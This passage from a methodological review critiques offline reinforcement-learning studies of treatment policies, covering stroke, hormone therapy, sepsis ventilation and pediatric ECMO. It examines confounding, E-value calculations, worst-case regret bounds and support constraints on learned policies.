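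That is ordinary confounding by a recorded cause, which remains because the model adjusted for it imperfectly. Rhee is right that prognosis can bias the estimate, but it can do so without a separate route through the reward. The statin estimates also look unstable for other reasons. In a breakdown by age and sex, the same type of model gives an overall benefit of 0.006 Rankin points without adjustment, whereas +0.0355 on the reward scale is about 0.21 points.

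Several other changes could have contributed to the fall in the policy's gain:

- The adjusted reward drops the terms for death and good recovery, so it measures a somewhat different outcome. A policy that prevented deaths could lose part of its advantage for this reason alone.
- Rhee trained a new policy for each reward. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% with the adjusted reward, although importance weights do not depend on the reward. The new policy was probably closer to what physicians did, which would leave less room for a gain.
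- The policy's state contains only 421 of the 743 features in the prediction model. If physicians responded to some of the others, the subtraction could remove real confounding that the state had left in.

The prediction model may also have used the Rankin score at discharge. Rhee describes the original features as available at admission, but says that the state leaves out some recorded after treatment decisions, including this score and the length of stay. The prediction model excluded only the treatments. If it used the discharge score, the subtraction would remove much of any benefit from the acute treatment, and the cancellation above would no longer hold.

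Rhee could tell these explanations apart by keeping one policy fixed, keeping the terms for death and good recovery, and subtracting a prediction based only on the 421 state features. Any change in the estimated gain would then be estimation error.

### The E-value

Rhee also calculated how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the gains. The E-value, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* defines it, is the smallest association that such a cause would need to have with both treatment and outcome, beyond the measured features, to account fully for an observed result. Both associations are risk ratios (RR), and for a result with a ratio above 1 the formula is

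E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If treated patients recover twice as often as untreated ones, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. An unrecorded cause that made treatment and recovery each 3.4 times as likely could produce that result even if the treatment did nothing, but a weaker cause could not.

For the gain of +0.0101, Rhee obtained an E-value of 18.37, which seems to rule out almost any realistic hidden cause. But a gain in average reward is not a risk ratio, so Rhee had to convert it, and did so with

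RR = exp(estimated gain / standard error)

The standard error measures statistical uncertainty and shrinks as the amount of data grows. This formula therefore gives even a tiny effect an enormous E-value if the data set is large enough, although more records don't remove a hidden cause. Rhee's sensitivity analysis shows the problem. The main calculation counts the 15 training runs as three independent results. Counting them as five raises the E-value to 35.79, and counting them as 15 raises it to 302.43, although the patients and the estimated gain are the same.

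An effect on a continuous outcome is usually converted to a risk ratio by first dividing it by the standard deviation between patients. *Stable Marital Histories Predict Happiness and Health Across Educational Groups* uses this conversion and gives the formula as RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d), where d is the standardised effect. The gain of +0.0101 is about 0.061 Rankin points and the standard deviation is 1.7, so d is 0.036, the risk ratio is 1.03 and the E-value is about 1.2. These figures are only approximate, because the reward also includes the deterioration penalty, but a hidden cause with quite weak links to treatment and outcome would be enough to explain the gain.

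Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high a value. The paper still treats 18.37 as evidence that the gain is robust to unrecorded causes, and attributes the gain's later disappearance to a problem in the reward. With an E-value near 1.2, the gain would have been vulnerable to unrecorded causes from the start, so there would be no contrast between early robustness and later disappearance to explain.

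*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also calculating the E-value for the confidence interval, naming likely unmeasured confounders, and comparing the E-values with the strength of measured confounders. The lower end of the interval for the standard gain is +0.0001, which gives an E-value of about 1.02 by the usual conversion.

### The limits Rhee reports

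Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the state's features hardly change. Of the seven that do, six record treatments and the seventh is stroke severity after 24 hours, which is missing for about 80% of patients. The second decision is therefore based on almost no new information about the patient, and in 73.4% of cases the policy selected the same drugs both times. Offline reinforcement learning can add little to simpler methods here, and the results provide little evidence about treatments that clinicians adjust repeatedly, such as vasopressors.

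Rhee also worried that the adjustment might remove part of a real treatment effect. In a test with artificial effects of known size, it removed 24–26% of their size, and a separate calculation for statins estimated the loss at 27%. Correcting for that loss would raise the adjusted gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045.

This loss is another sign of imperfect estimation. Suppose a drug adds 10 points to the outcome and 90% of a certain type of patient receive it. The predicted outcome for these patients includes 9 of those points, so after subtraction treated patients are 1 point above the prediction and untreated patients are 9 points below it, which is still a difference of 10 points. Some of that difference disappears only when the analysis pools patients who had different chances of treatment.

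The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit. These drugs mainly prevent further strokes, whereas the three-month Rankin score depends largely on the damage from the first. When Rhee looked at further ischaemic strokes in 32,583 patients, none of the three treatments tested (statins, two antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants) reduced them significantly. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, anticoagulants were associated with more recurrent strokes of any kind. Rhee attributes this to confounding by indication, because the patients who received anticoagulants had more severe strokes, and only 527 did not receive them.

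Rhee tried to avoid bias from unrecorded causes by comparing hospitals that prescribed anticoagulants at different rates. This works only if the hospitals are otherwise alike, but their patients differed significantly on 10 of 28 characteristics. The analysis also leaves out about 4,900 patients who had no three-month score and whose strokes were more severe on average. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants, as guidelines recommend, so there may have been little for any policy to improve.

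### The six-step checklist

From this experience, Rhee drew up a checklist for researchers who estimate that a learned policy is better than clinicians:

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report FQE, and do not rely on direct Q-values at least twice as large | Direct values were 5–131 times as large |
| 2 | Require an effective sample size of at least 10% | 0.21%, or 2.5% with the adjusted reward |
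| 3 | Calculate an E-value for unrecorded causes | 4.70 for the standard gain, 18.37 with the deterioration penalty |
| 4 | Repeat the evaluation with an adjusted reward | The gain was no longer significant |
| 5 | Compare the result with other causal methods | The statin estimate fell by 75%, and no treatment clearly reduced further strokes |
| 6 | Check whether differences between subgroups persist | A pattern by stroke severity did, a pattern by hospital did not |

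A checklist of this kind is needed. *Position* criticizes studies for defining states and treatments differently and lacking established baselines, which makes it hard to tell how much a learned policy improves on ordinary care. Rhee applied the checklist to three published studies, including the one on the AI Clinician, and found that none reported FQE or an equivalent method and none carried out the last three steps. This shows that the checks are uncommon, but not that they can separate good policies from bad ones. Rhee derived the checklist from the stroke results and says that it still needs validation on other data. A simulator would be a good place to start, because researchers could compare the checklist's results with how the policies actually perform.

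The first two steps help against extrapolation error, and the evidence for them goes well beyond this study. Researchers who fail the second step still have to decide what to do next. Rhee failed it and relied on FQE, which also has to extrapolate where few patients received the recommended drugs. Step 4 is worth keeping as a test of the fitted model. If an estimate changes when mathematically it should stay the same, researchers should not use it to claim an improvement.

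None of this protects against a cause that the registry never recorded, such as a physician's impression that a patient is too frail for anticoagulants. Only step 3 addresses such causes directly, and it needs the usual conversion instead of Rhee's. Even then, an E-value only shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reduce the gain to zero. Finding out how much harm the policy could do if the cause were stronger requires formal bounds on the policy's value.

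## Hormone therapy and causes missing from the records

Such bounds are hard to test, because nobody knows how strong the hidden causes in a set of hospital records were. Hormone therapy after the menopause offers a rare chance to test them. Observational studies suggested that it prevented heart disease, but a large randomised trial then found more heart disease among the women who took it. Researchers can therefore learn a policy from records of women who chose their own treatment and evaluate it on data from women whose treatment was assigned at random.

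### Observational studies against a randomised trial

Hormone therapy relieves hot flushes and prevents bone loss, and by the 1990s many doctors also expected it to protect the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 pooled analysis of observational studies, in which women taking oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease compared with women taking no hormones. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to this combination or a placebo, and the hormone group had 1.29 times the placebo group's risk (95% interval 1.02 to 1.63). *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the trial stopped the combined treatment early, in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years.

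The WHI also followed women who had decided with their doctors whether to take hormones. Kallus and Zhou (2018) write in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that hormones appeared to reduce heart disease by 40–50% among these women. A common explanation is that women who chose hormones also exercised more and ate better, habits that the data did not fully capture. Confounding by indication could have biased the results in the other direction if doctors were more likely to prescribe hormones to women with worse symptoms.

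Unrecorded causes may not explain the whole disagreement. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* points to study design, because the observational studies compared time on hormones with time off them, while the trial compared women starting hormones with women starting a placebo. Time since menopause also matters. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports that the relative risk in the trial was 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause and 1.71 for those at least 20 years past it. A policy learned from the observational study could therefore do badly on the trial for reasons other than unrecorded causes.

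### Limiting the influence of a hidden cause

Kallus and Zhou assume a limit on how strongly the hidden cause affects who receives treatment, rather than trying to estimate the cause itself. They then look for a policy that improves on current care for every possible effect within that limit. They published a later version of the work, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, in *Management Science* in 2021.

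The limit applies to the odds of treatment, which are the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it. Γ (gamma) is the most by which an unrecorded cause may multiply or divide these odds among patients with the same recorded condition:

1/Γ ≤ true odds of treatment / odds estimated from the records ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. If half the patients in a state received a drug, the estimated odds of receiving it are 1. Γ = 2 allows true odds between 1/2 and 2, so some patients may have had a 33% chance of receiving the drug and others a 67% chance.

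This makes the weights in importance sampling uncertain. A patient who had a 50% chance of the treatment they received would normally have a weight of 2. If the true chance lies between 33% and 67%, the weight can be anything from 1.5 to 3. Many sets of weights fit the records equally well, and each gives a different estimate of how a new policy would perform.

Regret is the average outcome under the new policy minus the average outcome under current care. Lower outcomes are better, so negative regret means the new policy is an improvement. Worst-case regret is the highest regret that any permitted set of weights can produce. To find it, the algorithm ranks patients by how much their outcomes count against the new policy, then gives the largest permitted weights to those above a cut-off and the smallest to the rest. It then adjusts the policy to reduce the worst-case regret, recalculates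 the weights, and repeats.

Current care has zero regret against itself, so the method keeps it unless another policy has a worst-case regret below zero. This means the method departs from existing practice only when the data support a gain at every permitted strength of confounding. In *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018), Kallus, Mao and Zhou derive the same rule for each type of patient separately. A patient keeps the current treatment when the range of possible treatment effects includes both benefit and harm.

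*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) measures regret against the best available policy instead of current care. Suppose current care leaves a type of patient untreated, and a drug could change their survival by anything from −2 to +8 percentage points. Kallus and Zhou's method leaves them untreated because a loss is possible. Under the 2025 criterion, missing a gain of eight points is as serious as causing a loss of eight, and the best unrestricted policy gives the drug to a random 80% of these patients. This criterion may be reasonable for choosing between two established drugs, but it does not ensure that the chosen policy does no worse than current care.

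Kallus and Zhou prove that the true regret is at most the estimated worst-case regret plus a margin that shrinks as the number of patients grows. The proof requires Γ to be large enough to cover the actual confounding. It also still requires support, meaning that every patient had some minimum chance of each treatment. If only 2% of similar patients received a patient's treatment, that patient has an ordinary weight of 50, and with Γ = 2 the permitted range is 25.5 to 99. The value of a policy that relies on a few such patients can therefore be very uncertain, even before accounting for random variation in a small sample.

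### The bound on the invented patients

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with an unrecorded sign of severe illness, 500 patients went without the drug and 120 of them died. The learned policy withheld the drug from everybody. In the worst case, the 120 who died each represent Γ times as many patients as the 380 who survived:

worst-case mortality = 120Γ / (120Γ + 380)

The clinicians' own mortality was 35%, which the records show directly, so the worst-case regret is the difference from 35%:

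| Γ | Worst-case mortality if nobody gets the drug | Worst-case regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | −11.0 |
| 1.5 | 32.1% | −2.9 |
| 2 | 38.7% | +3.7 |
| 9 | 74.0% | +39.0 |

The bound passes 35% near Γ = 1.7. A researcher who assumed a smaller Γ would still recommend withholding the drug, which would raise deaths from 350 to 400. With a larger Γ, the method would reject that policy and leave the decision to the clinicians.

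The true Γ in this example is 9, because the sign raises the odds of treatment from 1 to 9 in severely ill patients and lowers them to 1/9 in the others. The bound at Γ = 9 is much too pessimistic, since actual mortality without the drug would be 40%. Γ limits how strongly the hidden cause is linked to treatment but not how strongly it is linked to death, so the worst case allows for a sign that identifies exactly who will die. With the actual sign, 40% of untreated patients survive.

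The method avoids the harmful policy but does not find the best one, treating everybody, which would reduce mortality to 30%. Mortality among the 500 treated patients was 46%, and allowing for hidden causes can only raise the worst case above that.

### The test on hormone therapy

Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the WHI observational study and tested the policies on 13,594 women in the trial. Each woman in the trial had a 50% chance of receiving hormones, so researchers can estimate any policy's value from the trial data without knowing why women usually take hormones. In this test, "current care" meant giving hormones to nobody.

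The outcome was not heart disease. Kallus and Zhou used systolic blood pressure and subtracted an invented bonus for every woman who took hormones, to represent benefits such as relief from symptoms. A bonus of 0.93, for example, makes hormones worth taking if they raise blood pressure by less than 0.93 mmHg. They varied the bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 and learned a policy for each combination of bonus and Γ. These are some of the results on the trial, where a negative figure is an improvement over treating nobody:

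| Γ used in learning | Regret with a bonus of 0.93 | Regret with a bonus of 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.24 | −0.18 |
| 1.15 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 1.20 | −0.47 | +0.21 |
| 1.28 | +0.02 | +0.51 |
| 1.35 | +0.08 | +0.45 |
| 7.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a bonus of 0.93, the results fit the theory fairly well. The policy learned with almost no allowance for hidden causes did harm, as did two standard methods that made none. Moderate values of Γ gave an improvement, and a very large value led the method to treat nobody. Policies with moderate gains tended to give hormones to younger women, for whom the trial's heart disease results were also more favourable.

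With a bonus of 1.43, caution appears to have made the policy worse. The nearly unprotected policy improved on treating nobody, while those learned with Γ between 1.20 and 1.35 did worse. These results do not support Kallus and Zhou's claim that their approach "guarantees safety". The guarantee applies to patients from the same population as the records, and the women in the trial may have differed from those in the observational study.

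Chance is another possible explanation. The published formula for the test doubles each woman's full blood pressure, then adds it if she received hormones and subtracts it if she did not. For a policy that treats 10% of the women, with an average pressure of about 130 mmHg, the standard error is about 0.7 mmHg, which is larger than any figure in the table. Subtracting the average pressure from every reading first would reduce the error to around 0.1 mmHg, but the formula does not include this step. If the researchers also left it out, the test cannot distinguish a gain of 0.47 mmHg from no gain.

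Even with precise results, this would test only one decision, using a partly invented outcome. It would still be stronger evidence than the sepsis and stroke studies had for their policies, because random assignment removes confounding from the evaluation. The pair of studies is also an unusually hard case. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* notes that systematic reviews generally find good agreement between randomized and observational studies, although the sizes of the estimated effects often differ substantially.

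### Why the bounds widen over many decisions

Kallus and Zhou's method covers a single choice of treatment, but patients in intensive care receive a new dose every few hours. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows what happens when the same hidden cause affects every decision.

In their example, a treatment has no effect at all. Half the patients have a hidden advantage and will do well whatever happens, and the other half will do badly. Clinicians are slightly more likely to treat the first group. Namkoong and colleagues define Γ as the ratio between the odds of treatment at two values of the hidden cause, so Γ = 2 corresponds to treatment probabilities of 59% and 41% in this example. After one decision, 59% of the treated patients do well. Among patients treated at every one of 13 decisions, the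 ratio of those with the advantage to those without it is

(0.586 / 0.414)¹³ = 2^6.5 ≈ 91

so 99% of them do well. Importance sampling gives always treating a success rate of 99% and never treating a success rate of 1%, although both would achieve 50%. More data would not help. A bound that allows for this possibility has to be wide enough to include almost any result. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that when hidden causes can affect all the decisions, off-policy evaluation is almost always open to doubt.

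(Their Γ is not interchangeable with Kallus and Zhou's, which compares the true odds with the average in the records. In the example of 1,000 patients, the odds of treatment are 9 with the sign and 1/9 without it, so Namkoong and colleagues' Γ would be 81.)

### Confining the hidden cause to one decision

The bounds become much narrower if the hidden cause affects only one known decision. Namkoong and colleagues think this is plausible for antibiotics in sepsis. For instance, an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the first dose. After that, a trained team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

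Dividing every good outcome by Γ and multiplying every bad one by Γ gives a bound that is too pessimistic, because it ignores that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one. If every patient in the records survived with a reward of 1, this bound would be 0.5 at Γ = 2, although reweighting survivors cannot produce a death. Namkoong and colleagues require the weights to average one. They also adjust only the estimates for patients who did not receive the treatment in question at that decision, because the records already contain the other patients' outcomes under it. The calculation then becomes a form of regression in which outcomes below the prediction count Γ times as much as those above it, which pulls the prediction down towards the worst case.

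They tested the method on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, over at most five decisions. They compared policies that gave or withheld antibiotics at the first decision and otherwise acted identically. The simulated clinicians gave antibiotics more often to patients with better prospects, so ordinary off-policy evaluation exaggerated the benefit. Antibiotics were still better, and the new bound supported that conclusion at Γ = 2, but the simple bound did not. When the researchers raised the true Γ to 5, the conclusion held for assumed values up to 5.6 with the new bound but only up to 1.75 with the simple one.

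The other test used a simulator, based on a randomised trial, of therapy for children with autism who speak very little. One plan gave every child a speech-generating device from the start. An adaptive plan began with language sessions and added the device at week 12 for children who were progressing slowly. The simulated clinicians had few devices and gave them at week 12 to the children they expected to benefit most, but the data did not include their reasons.

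With a true Γ of 2, ordinary evaluation favoured the adaptive plan in a version of the simulation where it was worse. The new lower bound correctly showed that the hidden cause could account for the plan's whole apparent advantage. In another version the adaptive plan was better, and the bound supported it for assumed values of Γ up to 4.2. The method could therefore cast doubt on a false conclusion without rejecting a true one, whereas a bound wide enough to cover every possibility would have cast doubt on both.

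In both simulations, the researchers allowed only one decision to be confounded. That assumption suits a first dose of antibiotics better than it suits vasopressors, which doctors adjust repeatedly in response to what they see at the bedside. Namkoong and colleagues say that allowing for even two to five confounded decisions would require a different mathematical approach. Their estimates also became unreliable beyond about ten decisions because too few patients matched the policy, and the sepsis stays in MIMIC-III averaged 13. Pace and colleagues' penalty, which is based on disagreement between models, can handle longer sequences, but comparing a few fitted models does not guarantee a limit on the harm.

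### How large should Γ be?

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can estimate Γ from the records. The same data are compatible with Γ = 1 and Γ = 9, and the guarantee does not hold if the chosen value is too small. If the value is too large, the method returns current care.

One way to choose Γ is to compare a missing cause with the recorded ones. Kallus and Zhou removed each recorded variable in turn from the hormone data and calculated how much the estimated odds of treatment changed. For most variables, the odds changed by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and a factor of 0.8 corresponds to Γ = 1.25. Age and a few others had larger effects. Someone who believes that no missing cause matters as much as age might choose a Γ of around 1.2. Kallus and Zhou also calculated how each policy would perform if the true Γ differed from the one used to learn it. A policy learned with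 Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to a true Γ of about 1.2, but one learned with Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true Γ was between 1.1 and 1.2.

This comparison gives the choice some basis, but the missing causes may not resemble the recorded ones. The comparison is also specific to the setting. In Pace and colleagues' intensive-care records, some factors changed the probability of a treatment more than eightfold. Those changes are maximums, whereas Kallus and Zhou's range describes most patients, but they still suggest that 1.2 would be far too low for intensive care.

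The alternative is to report the Γ at which a conclusion fails and let clinicians judge whether a hidden cause could be that strong. Namkoong and colleagues call this value the design sensitivity. It plays a similar role to the E-value in the stroke study, except that the E-value also accounts for how strongly the hidden cause affects the outcome. In the example of 1,000 patients, the conclusion fails at a Γ of 1.7, which corresponds to a sign that raises the probability of treatment from 50% to 63%. A doctor who treats nearly everyone with mottled skin would know that this sign has a stronger effect than that. The same doctor might not know whether a combination of impressions could reach 5.6, and clinicians cannot judge the strength of a cause that no one has thought of.

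### Worst-case regret for ventilation in sepsis

Worst-case regret can also be used without a Γ when a different kind of information is missing. In *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, Huang and Jiang (2026) apply it to data on 1,429 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis and severe organ failure, 861 of whom received mechanical ventilation. The outcome was whether a patient's organ-failure score was the same or better after 48 hours, but patients who died had no score.

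Comparing survivors' scores would be misleading, because some very ill patients may have a score only because ventilation kept them alive. Huang and Jiang therefore compare scores only among patients who would survive with or without ventilation. Nobody can identify all of these patients, but if ventilation never causes a death, the records can be used to bound how well they would have done on a ventilator. The policy minimises worst-case regret within those bounds and must keep survival at least as high as under a chosen comparison policy.

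The recommendations depended almost entirely on that comparison. The learned policy recommended ventilating 52 patients when the comparison was ventilating nobody and 1,401 when it was ventilating everybody, so at least 1,349 of the 1,429 patients received opposite recommendations from the same data. The guaranteed gain was 2.7 percentage points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, where the estimated policy also slightly broke the survival rule.

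This drawback arises because the method changes treatment only when it can rule out a loss. When the data are mostly inconclusive, the learned policy mostly matches the one it started from, so it is safer to start from actual practice than from an arbitrary rule. With the observed pattern of ventilation as the baseline, the method changed the recommendation for only 94 patients.

Even those changes assume there are no unrecorded causes. Huang and Jiang adjust for age, organ failure, consciousness, kidney function and blood oxygen, but doctors may also base ventilation decisions on how hard a patient is struggling to breathe or on the patient's wishes about life support. Allowing for unrecorded causes as well would widen the range of possible results and leave fewer than 94 patients, perhaps none, with an assured gain from a different decision. The analysis also counts patients who were alive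 but had no recorded score at 48 hours as dead.

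## Life support for children, with choices limited to what clinicians have often done

Methods based on worst-case regret keep current care when a hidden cause could turn an apparent gain into a loss. A simpler approach keeps it when the records contain too few examples of the alternative. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) tried this on the records of 78 children on life support. Its policy can favour an action over the clinicians' usual choice only if clinicians took that action at least 5, 10 or 15 times in similar states. This limit addresses extrapolation error but not confounding, because clinicians can have an unrecorded reason for a common treatment as easily as for a rare one.

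The children were on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and returns the blood. ECMO can keep a child alive while the heart or lungs are failing, but staff have to keep adjusting the machine, and the children are at risk of brain injury. Experience is scarce. An international registry recorded only 2,394 uses in children in 2021. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, argues that nobody can fill the gaps in knowledge by trying new strategies on critically ill children.

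### Actions and rewards

The records cover more than 6,000 hours, with measurements averaged over each hour. The policies control four settings: blood flow through the machine, oxygen flow, and the oxygen concentration in the machine and in the ventilator. For each setting, the action is "increase", "decrease" or "same", depending on whether the hourly change exceeds a limit chosen by physicians. For blood flow, this limit is 10 mL per kilogram per minute. Combining the settings would give 81 actions, so the researchers learned a separate policy for each setting.

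The reward rises or falls every hour with the child's stability, which depends on how far eight measurements, including blood pressure and lactate, are outside their target ranges. A first abnormal score on a neurological assessment subtracts 5 points, continuing injury subtracts between 5 and 10, and recovery adds 5. The reward has no separate term for death.

### The support rule

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues sorted the hours into 100 clusters of similar states and counted how often clinicians took each action in each cluster. An action has support in a cluster if its count there reaches a threshold. The learned policy gives each unsupported action the same probability as the clinician policy does, and gives all the remaining probability to the supported action with the highest Q-value.

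Suppose that one cluster contains 100 hours and the threshold is 5:

| Action | Times chosen | Q-value | Clinician policy | Unrestricted policy | Limited policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 80 | −3 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Increase | 17 | −2 | 17% | 0% | 97% |
| Decrease | 3 | +1 | 3% | 100% | 3% |

Unrestricted learning picks "decrease" on the strength of three examples. The limited policy leaves "decrease" at 3% and moves the other 97% to "increase". The estimated values are:

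clinicians: 0.80 × (−3) + 0.17 × (−2) + 0.03 × 1 = −2.71

limited policy: 0.97 × (−2) + 0.03 × 1 = −1.91

If the true value of "decrease" were −8, the unrestricted policy would perform very badly. The limited policy's value would fall to −2.18 and the clinicians' to −2.98, so the limited policy would still be better by 0.80. The error doesn't change this difference because the limited policy and the clinicians choose "decrease" equally often. The Bellman update also weights the Q-values by the limited policy's probabilities instead of taking their maximum, so an error of 9 points in this Q-value adds only 0.27 to the estimated value of the state.

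All three thresholds give the same result in this cluster, but clusters in the study were smaller. Each policy was learned from two-thirds of the children, which gives roughly 42 hours per cluster. With the same proportions, clinicians would have chosen "same" 34 times, "increase" seven times and "decrease" once. "Increase" has support at a threshold of 5, but at 10 or 15 only "same" does, and the policy reproduces the clinicians' frequencies.

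### The results

The researchers compared the limited policy with ordinary fitted Q-iteration and with imitation learning, which predicts what a clinician would do and ignores the reward. The imitation model first predicts whether the clinician will change a setting, then in which direction. Disagreement is the share of hours in which a policy's most probable action differs from the clinician's, averaged over the four settings:

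| Policy | Estimated value (FQE) | Disagreement | Balance Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Limited, threshold 5 | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Limited, threshold 10 | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 |
| Limited, threshold 15 | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 |

A higher threshold keeps the policy closer to the clinicians' choices, as intended. Raising it from 5 to 10 nearly halves the disagreement and lowers the estimated value by about half a point. Raising it further to 15 changes little.

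With a threshold of 5, the limited policy scores 1.28 points higher than the imitation policy, about a quarter of the penalty for a first abnormal neurological score. Part of this difference could come from the two policies imitating clinicians in different ways rather than from better treatment. The limited policy falls back on the frequencies of clinicians' choices in each cluster, whereas the imitation policy comes from a separate model, and the study gives no estimated value for the frequencies alone.

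The Balance Score is the harmonic mean of estimated value and agreement, each rescaled using the best and worst results in the comparison. Adding another policy could therefore change the scores of all the others.

### What the guarantees require

Fujimoto and colleagues had already developed batch-constrained Q-learning, which limits a policy to recorded actions. In its simplest form, the Bellman update takes the maximum only over actions that the records contain for that state. They prove that the resulting policy matches or beats the one that collected the data, starting from any recorded state, if the same action in the same state always has the same result. One example of each action is then enough, but patients respond less predictably, so one good result is weak evidence that a treatment works.

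*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted the method to a fixed list of actions. On several Atari video games, the adapted version outperformed earlier algorithms, which had done worse than the policy that collected the data. It excludes any action whose estimated probability is below a set fraction of the most common action's probability. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers, 2025) used a fraction of 0.3 for fluid and vasopressor doses.

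A minimum count is a better guide than that fraction to how much evidence there is. In the invented cluster, the fraction would exclude "increase" because 17% is less than 0.3 × 80%, or 24%, and it would still do so with a thousand times as many records in the same proportions. In a cluster with two uses of "same" and one of "increase", it would allow "increase" on the basis of a single hour.

The count rule comes from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, who call the method SPIBB. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most a certain margin worse than the baseline policy that collected the data. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a known baseline policy. It also needs a high enough count. They start from a formula for the count that every action in every state would need if learning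 were unrestricted:

count ≥ 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)

V is the largest possible total reward, ζ the acceptable margin, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the acceptable chance of failure. With 100 states, three actions, the ECMO study's discount factor of 0.99, a margin of 10% of V and a 5% chance of failure, each action in each cluster would need about 630 million examples. SPIBB's guarantee depends on the count similarly, so a threshold of 5, 10 or 15 is far too low for the guarantee to be meaningful here.

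Formulas of this kind allow for extremely unfavourable cases, and Laroche and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting to adjust. They generated 100,000 data sets for each of several small simulated problems, and SPIBB did better than the existing algorithms on average and in the worst 1% of runs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) found that a threshold of 10 was the best compromise in its experiments. Low thresholds can therefore work well in small simulations with no hidden causes, but for children on ECMO this is weaker evidence than a guarantee would be.

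### Agreement and estimated value as tests

The study measures safety by disagreement with clinicians. The limited policy will almost inevitably show little disagreement, because the rule keeps its choices close to theirs. The measure is also a poor guide to harm, because it counts raising the blood flow the same whether the clinician left it alone or lowered it. Since clinicians mostly left the settings unchanged, a policy that never changed them might agree with clinicians very often.

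A clinician using the system would see all four recommendations together. If disagreements on the four settings were independent, the limited policy with 20% disagreement on each setting would differ from the clinician on at least one in 59% of hours (1 − 0.8⁴).

Other researchers present agreement with clinicians as a merit. *From Black Box to Bedside*, a study of sepsis treatment, reports that adding imitation to the training raised agreement from 23% to 91% without lowering the policy's estimated value. Higher agreement may make doctors more willing to use the policy, but it also leaves fewer decisions that the policy could improve.

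FQE can't show whether a policy is safe either. It gives the unrestricted policy by far the best score, but many of the Q-values used in that score must be for actions with few examples. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues sensibly prefer the limited policy despite its lower score. Their evidence that it improves on imitation also comes from FQE, although the estimate should be more reliable where the recommended actions have more examples. They acknowledge that neither FQE nor agreement with clinicians establishes benefit or safety.

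The Q-values also include rewards from only about the next 11 hours, while the average record lasts 80. Each pass of fitted Q-iteration or FQE adds rewards from one hour later, and the researchers stopped both after ten passes. A brain injury found on the third day therefore has no direct effect on the estimated value of a decision on the first day, although preventing such injuries is the policy's long-term aim.

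### Five hours are not five children

The support threshold counts hours, and neighbouring hours from the same child are usually similar. Five uses of an action could all come from one child in one afternoon. Each policy was learned from about 52 children, fewer than the number of clusters, so some clusters may consist largely of one child's records. Counting the children who received an action would be a stricter test and would need no new data.

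A cluster may also combine children who need different care. Venovenous ECMO supports only the lungs, while venoarterial ECMO also supports the heart. The type of ECMO is only one of many features used for clustering, so a cluster can contain both. Ten increases in blood flow for children with failing hearts would count as support for increasing it in a child with a healthy heart. The Q-value uses the child's own measurements, but it may still be an extrapolation in that case.

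Because the four settings are learned separately, the policies could together recommend a combination that nobody tried. Clinicians may often have raised the blood flow in a cluster and often lowered the oxygen concentration, but never done both in the same hour. Each action would still be allowed because it is common on its own. The Q-values for one setting can also include the effects of another. If clinicians usually raised blood flow and oxygen flow together, the Q-values for each setting would include the whole improvement, even if only one change caused it.

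### Longer records for children with brain injuries

The researchers kept the first 48 hours of a child's record if all the neurological scores were normal, and everything up to the last assessment if an injury persisted or worsened. All data after the first 48 hours therefore come from children who had an abnormal score at some point.

The study does not report how many children were in each group. If half the children had only normal scores, the others must have averaged 112 hours for the overall average to be 80. Those others would account for 70% of the hours, so the clinicians' frequencies would mostly describe the care of children with brain injuries.

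This could also distort the Q-values. Suppose clinicians usually reduce the blood flow after a few days to prepare a child to come off the machine. The records would contain these reductions mainly for injured children, because the other children's later hours are missing. Reducing the flow could then look harmful even if it caused none of the injuries. A support threshold would not reveal this, since the records may still contain many reductions. FQE would not reveal it either, because the researchers cut the test records in the same way.

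Keeping the same number of hours for every child still on ECMO would remove this dependence on the outcome, but it would not solve the timing problem found in the insulin records, where clinicians often responded to a measurement within the same hour.

### Common treatments can still be confounded

A policy can be harmful even if clinicians have often made the choices it recommends. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with an unrecorded sign of severe illness, withholding the drug from everybody was harmful, yet it would meet every threshold in the ECMO study and the limit in batch-constrained Q-learning.

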